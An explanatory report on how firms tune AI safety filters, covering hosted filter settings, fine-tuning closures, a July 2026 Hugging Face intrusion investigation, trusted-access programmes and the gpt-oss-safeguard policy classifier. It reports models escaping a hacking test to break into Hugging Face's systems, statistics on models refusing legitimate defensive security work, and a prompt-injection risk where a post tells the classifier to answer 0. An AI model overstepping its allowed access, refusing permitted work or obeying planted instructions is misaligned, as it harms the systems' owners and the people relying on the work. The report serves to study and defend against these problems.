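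The sample must include messages that the filter let through. The airline can find false alarms among the blocked messages, and passengers may complain about those, but nobody is likely to report a harmful message that the model answered. The sample must also be large. The airline would expect only about ten harmful messages in a random sample of 1,000. The strict setting would catch nine or ten of them and the looser one eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 20,000, it would expect about 200 harmful messages, of which the strict setting would catch around 190 and the looser one around 160. The airline could label fewer messages by sampling borderline ones more heavily and correcting for that in the calculation.

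Such a test is easier to run on live traffic if the filter can report what it would have blocked without blocking it. Bedrock customers can choose this for any content filter, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. Foundry has an equivalent for the four harm categories, called annotate-only mode, but it needs approval. Customers without approval can come close by setting the filter to block only high-severity content and reading the labels on everything milder.

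Microsoft advises customers to start with a restrictive setting, relax it once they have confirmed acceptable behaviour, and measure again after every change. Measuring requires people who can label messages and interpret the counts, and the studies of fairness toolkits suggest that many firms would struggle with the interpretation.

### Fine-tuning services

Filter settings don't change the model. To retrain a closed model, a firm has to use a fine-tuning service from its provider or a cloud company. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages, which are listed on its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it. On July 2, it did the same for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

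Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. The company plans to remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models on October 23, 2026. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion among developers, one asked whether the money and computing spent on such a model would then be wasted. Much of it would be, because the customer never had the model's weights, though it can reuse its training examples on another model.

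Tessl, a software company that wrote about OpenAI's email to developers, reports that OpenAI explained the closure on commercial and technical grounds, saying that newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning. OpenAI's timetable includes no safety reason. A year earlier, OpenAI had recommended the service to businesses by comparing a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit.

Microsoft, by contrast, has let existing customers continue fine-tuning two older models in Foundry, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). The company says in the post that "hundreds of customers" had used fine-tuned versions. That seems a small number for models it describes as among its most popular, and it suggests that few firms fine-tune models even when the provider supplies the tools.

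A provider can screen the examples a customer uses for fine-tuning, test the finished model, or monitor the model in use. OpenAI's timetable deals with access and does not describe any such checks. AWS has documented monitoring. In April 2026 it said it might run its abuse classifiers on models customers had fine-tuned through Bedrock, and its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* reserves the same right for customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models. These checks matter because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it.

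### The case for fixed safeguards

Providers argue that most customers are better off with safeguards they don't have to build. On Microsoft's forum, the moderator who answered Jonathan described the Foundry filters as a way for the platform to enforce checks automatically. Calling the detection service directly is more flexible, but the customer has to write and maintain the logic. The providers' argument is strong for a firm without specialists. Few of the product managers whom Smith and colleagues surveyed had done adversarial testing, and a filter that is on from the first day protects users of untested products.

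A central supplier can also spread the cost of improvements across its customers. In June 2025 AWS introduced a new tier of its filters that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). An airline might well have passengers who write in that many languages, but few airlines could afford to build such filters themselves.

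Providers can also see patterns that no single customer can. If someone tries the same attack on 50 companies' assistants, each company may notice one odd message, but the provider can notice all 50. AWS has described using its classifiers to find recurring behaviour and sharing the resulting figures with the companies whose models it hosts. This monitoring works only if customers can't opt out at will, because those who intend misuse would opt out. The same reasoning supports Google's refusal to let anyone adjust its protection against child abuse material.

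InfoQ (2026) reported in June that customers who used Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the models' replies for 30 days and allow human review of them. Anthropic presented this as a safety requirement.

### The case against them

Critics of that arrangement objected that companies had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS. That kind of guarantee helps a product pass a bank's legal and security reviews. Securosis, a security analysis firm, argued that without the guarantee, Bedrock was simply Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

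The terms then changed again. By July AWS's *Data retention* listed sharing with providers as a legacy mode. By November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS kept all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, might have its own staff review flagged messages, and did not pass them to Anthropic. Some customers could postpone this until the end of the year. These terms are better for a bank worried about its data, but a bank that had rejected the model in June would have had to repeat its review a few weeks later, and one that had accepted it would have had to check what it had now agreed to.

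Changes to a model's refusals are harder to notice, because they don't appear in a contract. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for public-sector customers, says that refusals vary even between versions of the same model family and advises firms to re-evaluate their choice of model periodically. A customer that doesn't keep a set of test messages may learn of a change only when its users complain.

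The guide also says that these safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate business need. It gives the examples of police analysts who review threats, health workers who process notes on people in crisis, and moderators who read users' reports. These workers all routinely handle violent or disturbing text. On Microsoft's forum, a customer called JDA reported that the violence filter was blocking an agent built for professional use. Rewriting the agent's instructions in clinical language helped only partly, because the search results the agent retrieved still triggered the filter.

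Forum posts show that such problems occur, but not how often, since customers whose filters work have little reason to post. Posters can also mistake the cause. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that Microsoft's filters rejected requests to book medical appointments even at their loosest setting. But Foundry normally returns an error code when it blocks a request, and Mujtaba was getting a polite apology. The apology more likely came from the model's training, in which case no filter setting would have helped.

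For refusals of that kind, AWS recommends checking that the provider's policies permit the work and then testing several models on the firm's own data. Testing takes some skill, but the firm may well find another model that does the work. If none does, the firm can ask the provider for an exception, such as the special access some providers give to verified security teams, or run a model whose refusals it can change itself.

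## Hugging Face, July 2026: hosted models refuse an incident investigation

Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing platform, met refusals of this kind in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. An AI agent had entered part of its internal systems and reached some datasets and credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company described the investigation on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it did not yet know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack after breaking out of an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

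### What the investigators needed from a model

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The investigators had to put these in order, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They also wanted to extract traces that would reveal the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face says this usually takes days. Its team used language-model agents to go through the whole log and finished in hours.

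The team first tried the most capable hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material. According to Hugging Face, these safeguards can't distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then used its own infrastructure to run the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

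Hugging Face did not name the hosted models at first. On July 16, it wrote that using them "did not work". In a second report, which Fortune (2026) quoted on July 29, it said that it had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they "refused a large part of that work". The later claim is narrower, since the models evidently accepted some requests.

Hugging Face itself estimated the days saved, and its estimate concerns speed rather than accuracy. The analysis also left some questions open. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell leftover test code from malware, according to Rob Lee, writing on the website of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

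### Why the safeguards blocked a defender

When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 on June 30, it said it had deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests it knew were probably harmless. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that a request had to "look very clearly safe" to get through. A log full of attack commands can't meet that standard, and customers can't adjust the threshold. According to the newsletter aicentral, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That would not have helped much here, since Opus was also refusing.

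Researchers at the AI company Scale AI had already measured the problem in models from 2024 (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026, *Defensive Refusal Bias*). They analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% and GPT-4o refused 10.2%. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%, so open-weight models can refuse defenders' requests too.

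The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to incidents. They refused no requests for log analysis, the task that hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Hugging Face had to submit the attack material itself, and did so to newer models with stricter safeguards.

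The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that their work was authorised, against 11.6% of the rest. Refusals fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded the requests to leave out the mention of authorisation. This suggests that the gap didn't arise only because students mentioned it when a request already looked suspicious. Attackers also claim to be authorised, and a model that sees only text can't check whether the claim is true. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers.

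Refusals matter more when agents do the work. A student can rephrase a question the model refuses, but an agent may carry on with a gap in its results that nobody notices. Suppose Hugging Face had split 17,000 events into 170 batches of 100, and the model had refused batches at the study's 18.9% rate for incident response. About 32 batches would have gone unread, leaving some 3,200 events out of the timeline.

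### Avoiding the filter and keeping the data

The switch let Hugging Face complete the analysis without any attacker data or credentials leaving its own systems. A firm can have either benefit without the other, because they come from separate choices. Hugging Face got past the block by choosing a model that would do the work, and it kept the data in house by running that model itself.

| How the firm gets its model | Does a provider's filter apply? | Who receives the incident data? | What the firm must arrange |
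|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, ordinary access | Yes, at the provider's settings | The provider | An account |
| Hosted model, special access for verified defenders | Yes, but it blocks less | The provider | Approval, then set-up by an administrator |
| Open-weight model rented from a hosting company | Possibly the hosting company's | The hosting company | An account and a test for refusals |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | No | Nobody outside the firm | Hardware, engineers and a test for refusals |

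The test for refusals in the last two rows is necessary because an open-weight model keeps the refusals its maker trained into it. GLM-5.2's refusals did not prevent this investigation, and Hugging Face did not report retraining the model to remove them. It ran a different model, which is a level 1 change. It needed the weights to run the model on its own machines, apparently not to alter it.

### What it took, and who could copy it

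GLM-5.2 is free to use but expensive to run. NVIDIA (2026) released a compressed version on June 25, three weeks before the disclosure, under a licence that allows commercial use. Lorbus's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* describes a similar version by a Hugging Face user, which shrinks the model from about 1.37 terabytes to 459 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone still takes at least six graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Lorbus recommends eight, to leave room for the text the model is processing.

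Hugging Face did not say which machines it used, but its business includes hosting models, and according to The Stack it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue that summer. It already used language models to sort security alerts, and that system had helped detect the break-in. Its staff could also use agents to analyze a log and switch the model those agents ran on during an emergency. The company still brought in outside forensic specialists.

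An ordinary company may have more of these skills than it seems. Hugging Face's method required no fine-tuning, which had put off the security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed. A company with good systems engineers could set up GLM-5.2 on a suitable server, connect it to its logs and try it on an old incident whose timeline the company already knows. That trial would show whether the model refuses and whether it gets the timeline right. It would be harder to decide whether to pay for a server that the company may need for only a few days a year. A bank might find other uses for the server, but a small retailer probably wouldn't.

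In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for firms with fewer processors. Nobody replied with test results. A smaller model that misses a stolen credential could be worse than a slow human analyst, so a firm would have to test one before relying on it.

Renting access to GLM-5.2 is far cheaper. *GLM 5.2*, a page on a personal website, lists Z.ai's own price as $1.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. If each of 17,000 events took up 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), reading the whole log once would cost about $24. Agents would read it many times and also write output, but the input for even a hundred readings would cost only about $2,400. However, the log would leave the company, along with any working passwords in it. The company could first change the passwords or blank them out of the log, but this would take some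 time and it might miss one.

A firm could also rent a cloud server and install the weights there. It would control the model without buying hardware, but its data would sit on someone else's machines, as many firms' logs already do. A company with no engineers to spare is likely to call in forensic investigators, and can ask them in advance which models they use and where they run them.

### The case for keeping the filters

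Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was passing its findings on to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less conciliatory. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called it dangerous to depend on tools that might flag the user's account or refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so his comments call for some caution, although the refusals did happen.

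Attackers can also use open-weight models without a provider's permission. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but no provider monitors one who runs GLM-5.2 privately.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies had no reason to restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle. This follows only if attackers lose nothing by using the Chinese models. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which by then were no longer their makers' strongest models. Restricting the stronger models may therefore still deny attackers some capability, though less than if GLM-5.2 did not exist.

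### Wider access for verified defenders

Providers can also check who is asking and relax safeguards only for some customers. OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added tiers for people who gave further proof that they worked in cyber defence.

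In June, a month before the break-in, OpenAI's help pages described three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with "more precise safeguards" for work such as malware analysis. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the break-in.

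By late November OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak Trusted Access and divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, and companies, governments and individual adults can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, security capabilities and planned work. It also considers the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An administrator has to submit a company's application, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

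After approval, refusals fall only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. On most newer models, the user must also switch it on for the request. The Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and on earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires the Red tier. Models still refuse some requests under either tier, and OpenAI doesn't say how many. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal security work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Since July, members have also had to log in to ChatGPT with passkeys tied to a physical device (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*).

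The programme is less useful to a firm that wants zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and replies, because approval doesn't include it. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*, OpenAI said in April that access would stay more restricted where it knew less about who was using a model and why, and gave zero data retention as an example.

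Some advocates of wider access see this visibility as an advantage. In an IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University reposted as *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026), Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said providers should loosen restrictions for vetted defenders because the providers could trace any abuse. This is a good argument for a company that already trusts the provider with its data, but it doesn't help one whose log is full of customers' credentials and whose contracts forbid sharing them.

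Anthropic has also given selected organisations special access. According to aicentral, it first released its Mythos model through a scheme called Project Glasswing, only to organisations that manage critical infrastructure, so most companies would not have qualified.

OpenAI reviews each request and promises no quick decision, so a firm that applies to any such programme only after an attack may have to investigate without it. Lee's advice is blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." That is sound advice for a company that can afford to run a tested model. Special access is still worth having for a company that can't, if it is in place before an attack and staff have tried it on real attack material.

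## gpt-oss-safeguard: a safety classifier that applies the firm's own written rules

Customers of a hosted filter can usually choose how strict it is, but the provider decides what counts as hate or violence. A firm whose rules don't match those categories needs a filter that can apply the firm's own rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that does this, as a research preview. It comes in two sizes, 20b and 120b (roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters), and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and alter it freely.

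A firm that writes a policy for this model makes a level 3 change. The firm needs the weights only to run the model on its own machines.

### From policy to label

The firm puts its policy in the system prompt and the text to classify where a chat user's message would normally go. The model first works through the policy in intermediate text, then gives its answer separately in the format the policy specifies. The answer may be a 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a label with a short justification. The firm can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort is slower but lets the model consider how several rules interact. The firm's own software then acts on the answer, for example by deleting the text or passing it to a moderator.

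OpenAI first developed this method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model labelling tasks and rewarded judgments that matched those of human experts, so the model learned to apply whatever policy it received. Meta instead trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harm categories.

A firm can also paste its own policy into Llama Guard, but in one test the model still classified posts poorly. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tried this on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. They scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model catches most harmful posts and most of the posts it flags are harmful. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training on fixed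 categories seems to have made Llama Guard worse at following other policies.

### A game forum edits its policy

One of OpenAI's suggested uses is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Suppose the forum starts with this policy:

> **Instruction.** Answer 1 if the post breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. Name the rule and give a one-sentence reason.
>
> **Definition.** A cheat is software that gives a player an advantage the game forbids.
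>
> **Violates.** C1: posts that explain how a cheat works. C2: posts that offer a cheat for sale.
>
> **Allowed.** A1: posts that complain about cheating or report a cheater.
>
> **Examples.** "Selling a wallhack, message me" is 1, C2. "Ban everyone who uses aimbots" is 0, A1.

A player then writes, "The new aimbot reads enemy positions straight from memory. Devs, please encrypt them." An aimbot is a program that aims for the player. The post explains how a cheat works, which C1 forbids, but it is also a complaint, which A1 allows. The forum decides it wants such posts and rewrites C1. The labels and reasons in the table are illustrative, not real model outputs.

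| Wording of C1 | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Posts that explain how a cheat works" | 1, C1 | The post says how the aimbot finds its targets |
| "Posts that give steps, settings or a download that would help a reader use a cheat" | 0, A1 | The post asks for a fix and gives nothing a reader could use |

The edit needs no retraining, but it loosens a safeguard. A post that describes in detail how to hide an aimbot, without giving steps, might now get through. The forum can check for such posts by running both versions of the policy on the same past posts and reading every post whose label changed.

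It should also look for labels that should have changed but didn't. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image filters on pictures that are acceptable under one policy and unacceptable under another. Existing models often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow the changed rules. gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, but a text model could fail similarly if it treated any technical talk about aimbots as suspect.

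### How to read a score of 46.3%

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if its labels matched OpenAI's reference labels under every policy. OpenAI also tested the models on ToxicChat, a public set of users' questions to an open-source chatbot, and on a public moderation set it had released in 2022.

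| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

The scoring rule makes 46.3% look worse than it is, because a model gets credit only if it labels a text correctly under every policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's 46.3% would correspond to about 85.7% accuracy on each policy (0.857⁵ ≈ 0.46), and GPT-5's 43.2% to about 84.5%. The safeguard model's lead per policy would then be about one point over GPT-5 and about six over gpt-oss-120b, the general model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make it.

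OpenAI doesn't report how many policies the test had, and errors are unlikely to be independent, since a sarcastic post can confuse a model under several policies at once. If there were five policies, a joint score of 46.3% could still mean an average accuracy per policy of anywhere from 46% (if every failed text failed all five) to 89% (if each failed just one). The score also combines false positives with missed violations, so a firm can't use it to tell which kind of mistake to expect.

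OpenAI doesn't give the number of test texts either. A three-point gap between two models could well be chance with 1,000 texts, but almost certainly not with 10,000. The reference labels were also OpenAI's own, and its method trains models to match expert judgments on this kind of task. A forum with very different rules may therefore find that gpt-oss-safeguard has less of an advantage over GPT-5.

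GPT-5 did slightly better on ToxicChat. The 20b model did about as well as the 120b model on both public sets, which may be more useful to a small firm because the smaller model needs much less hardware.

### Weaknesses that OpenAI reports

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that such training may be worthwhile for more complex risks. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the non-profit ROOST, says that classifiers trained on only thousands of examples will probably do better. A forum with 5,000 labelled posts would therefore have to try both approaches to find out which suits it.

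The model's reasoning is also less reliable than it looks. ROOST presents the model's ability to explain its decisions as a gain in transparency, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. A moderator can use the reasoning to investigate an odd label, but should check that the cited rule exists and fits the post before quoting it to a user.

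Another weakness appears in tests of the models as chat assistants, a use OpenAI advises against. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in its system prompt. The 20b model scored 0.512 at resisting this, against 0.639 for the general model it came from, and the 120b model scored 0.728 against 0.780. OpenAI considers resistance to manipulation less important here because it recommends the models only for internal use. This understates the risk somewhat, because strangers write the posts the model reads, even if only the forum's staff operate it. Each post goes in the user message, as the attack did in the test, so someone selling cheats could add a line that tells the model to answer 0. The scores come from chat, so they don't show how often this would work on a classifier, and the forum would need to test it.

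### Tests by other researchers

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guard models and general models from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells such products. Its test of requests to an AI system used 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (fixed categories, strict mode) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
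| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's hosted moderation model | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-20b (general model) | 61.9% | 0.2% | 1.80 |

OpenAI's extra training seems to have helped a lot, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did far better than gpt-oss-20b. However, the comparison could favor either model, because the researchers left out the requests on which gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict, about a fifth of the total. There were no false positives among the 300 harmless requests, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which would mean nearly 1,300 false alarms on 99,000 harmless messages.

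A firm that only wants to block common kinds of harm would do better with Qwen3Guard, which was more accurate and more than twice as fast. The test by Waibl and colleagues shows that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a competent general filter. But the test left out borderline content, which is the main reason to write a policy, so it doesn't show how well the model would apply the forum's rule about aimbots.

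Majumdar and colleagues tested models on a platform's own rules, but did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. With Bluesky's full policy, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 on the random posts and its closed Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60, while the moderation system Bluesky was using scored 0.22. The researchers judged only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) harmful, so the gap between Gemma and Gemini may reflect only a handful of posts. Gemma's lead over Bluesky's system is more convincing, because Gemma caught 67% of the harmful posts and Bluesky's system caught only 12%.

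These results suggest that a firm with unusual rules could give its policy to a general open-weight model instead of using a dedicated guard model. Specialised training can even make a model worse at this task. Shieldstral, a guard model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, while the general Mistral model it derives from scored 0.35. OpenAI's own figures suggest the opposite for gpt-oss-safeguard, so a firm should test both kinds of model on its own posts before choosing.

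### Writing a policy that a model can follow

The firm has to write rules that leave little room for interpretation. OpenAI and ROOST recommend that the policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short examples. They advise against words like "usually" and suggest sending ambiguous cases to a person. The policy should also specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, which the forum's first version did not do.

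The best examples are close to the line between allowed and prohibited content. A sample policy in the guide, on dangerous online challenges among teenagers, allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but prohibits the same question with "to try the challenge" at the end. Benadryl is an allergy medicine, and the challenge is to take too much of it. The policy's writers supplied these labels. Obvious examples alone, such as a recipe for an overdose, don't help the model classify the borderline questions that a pharmacy's chat assistant would receive.

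The length of platforms' policies is another difficulty. According to the guide, early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable results at around 10,000. Bluesky's policy has 3,014 words, or very roughly 4,000 tokens, and Meta's has 26,298 words. A large platform would therefore have to condense its rules or split them up. OpenAI and ROOST also found that putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so a platform that splits its rules may have to run the model several times on each post.

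Condensing the rules has its own risks. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules made general models flag roughly half as many posts and raised their F1 scores by up to 25%. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions on one set of posts, it never cited about half of the 177 rules. A firm could start by cutting the uncited rules, but a rule that seldom applies may still be necessary.

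In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps in protection or overly broad filtering. It published six ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, with advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, and described them as a starting point. The policy on dangerous challenges shows how easily a draft can go wrong, because it specifies two different output formats, VALID or INVALID at the top and a code from DC0 to DC3 at the bottom. Software that expects one format may break when it receives the other.

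### Testing the policy

To judge a policy, the forum has to test it on posts that people labelled before seeing the model's answers, including plenty of borderline cases. Two people should label each post separately, because disagreement between them may mean the policy is unclear. Some disagreements will remain however clear the policy is. Majumdar and colleagues took posts that one model had called rude and another had called safe, and asked two members of their team which decision was better. The two agreed in only 40% of cases.

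If the forum edits its policy until the model classifies every test post correctly, it may have fitted the policy to those posts and learned little about how the policy handles new ones. It should keep some labelled posts aside for a final check. A few hundred posts may be enough, far fewer than training a classifier requires, but the forum has to retest the policy after each edit.

The firm also has to repeat this work when it changes models. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts for spotting harmful requests on four general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a very short prompt and 86.1% with a longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved with the longer prompt, from 74.5% to 84.5%. A policy that works well with gpt-oss-safeguard may need rewriting for the model that replaces it.

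Forums with users in several languages need test posts in each language. OpenAI gave the models general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, and the 20b model at high reasoning effort averaged 80.2% in German but 52.6% in Yoruba. The questions didn't test classification, but a model that understands a language poorly is unlikely to moderate posts in it well.

Most of this work needs people who know the rules and the users well. Moderators already decide borderline cases and argue about wording, so a firm that has moderators may find it easier to adopt written policies than retraining. The security teams described earlier also adopted safeguards that resembled their ordinary work and did not take up fine-tuning. A start-up with two engineers and no moderators could install the model in an afternoon and still have no good policy for it to apply.

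### Which messages to send to the model

Reasoning about every message takes time and costs money. The cloud company Vercel rents out the 120b model, and its *GPT OSS Safeguard 120B* lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If the forum has a 500-token policy, its posts average 100 tokens, and the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and answer (all invented figures), classifying a million posts would cost about $270. With a 10,000-token policy, it would cost nearly $1,700, because the model has to read the policy again for every post.

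A half-second delay per post matters little on a forum but would be noticeable in a voice assistant. To limit delays, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. In some cases it also lets content through immediately and checks it afterwards, so it can still step in. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

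The first filter has to catch nearly every harmful post, because gpt-oss-safeguard checks only the posts that the first filter passes on. If the forum's first filter catches 98% of harmful posts and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 89% of those, together they catch about 87%. If the first filter catches only 80%, the total falls to 71%, and even a perfect policy couldn't raise it above 80%. A first filter that passes on 5% of all posts would cut the forum's bill from $270 to about $14 per million posts, plus the cost of the first filter.

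ROOST makes a free rules engine, Osprey, that can do this kind of routing. It can handle simple cases itself, such as posts that contain a banned link, and call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones. It also records which rule called the model and the model's output. An engineer has to connect Osprey to the forum's systems and decide what counts as ambiguous.

### Who uses it

OpenAI says it worked on gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro during early testing, before the model's release. OpenAI doesn't claim that any of the four runs the model on live traffic.

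ROOST has been the most vocal of the early testers. Its technology chief, Vinay Rao, called the model "skillful at understanding different policies", but gave no figures. ROOST also has a stake in the model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes it as a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025 to build shared safety tools, so that smaller platforms don't have to start from nothing. One of the other three early testers is also a ROOST founder.

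The clearest evidence of production use concerns Safety Reasoner, the model OpenAI describes using in products including ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2. It scored 52.2% on the test with several policies, while the larger public model scored 46.3%, so the two are related but not the same. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* nonetheless says that the release lets everyone study a moderation model "currently used" in important products. OpenAI's experience shows that the method can work at scale for a company with enormous computing resources and its own policy experts.

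Other signs of interest are weaker because they aren't evidence that a deploying firm relies on the model. Vercel's price list shows that firms can rent it, and researchers have compared the 20b version with their own methods, as in *CourtGuard* (2026). Some firms may well rely on it without saying so, since publishing how a filter works helps people get past it.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. The six policies for teenagers, from March 2026, were additions for the existing model. In November 2026 the company announced a single-purpose tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*), which doesn't replace a classifier that accepts any policy. Firms that downloaded the 2025 weights can keep using them in any case, unlike customers whose fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the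 base model.

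## Guard models trained by the firms that use them

A firm may write a clear policy and still find that no available guard model applies it well. It can then make a level 4 change by training a guard model on its own examples. Training takes much more work than editing a policy, so the firm first needs some evidence that ready-made models don't work well enough for its kind of product.

### What general guard models miss in finance

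In 2023, Meta published the first Llama Guard, a Llama language model fine-tuned to sort texts by a short list of harms, such as violence, sexual content and criminal planning. NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma followed with similar lists. A firm can put its own categories in the prompt instead, but Llama Guard's poor results with Bluesky's policy suggest that this may not work well.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, a financial data and software company, tested how well such models work in finance. They listed risks for investment firms, including leaks of confidential information and investment advice from systems that should stay impartial. Testers tried to cause these failures in several question-answering systems. Annotators judged 5,898 of the testers' questions unsafe and 4,502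 safe. Finance specialists also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that a filter should never flag.

| Guard model | Unsafe questions caught, original categories | Unsafe questions caught, finance categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, original categories | Ordinary questions flagged, finance categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
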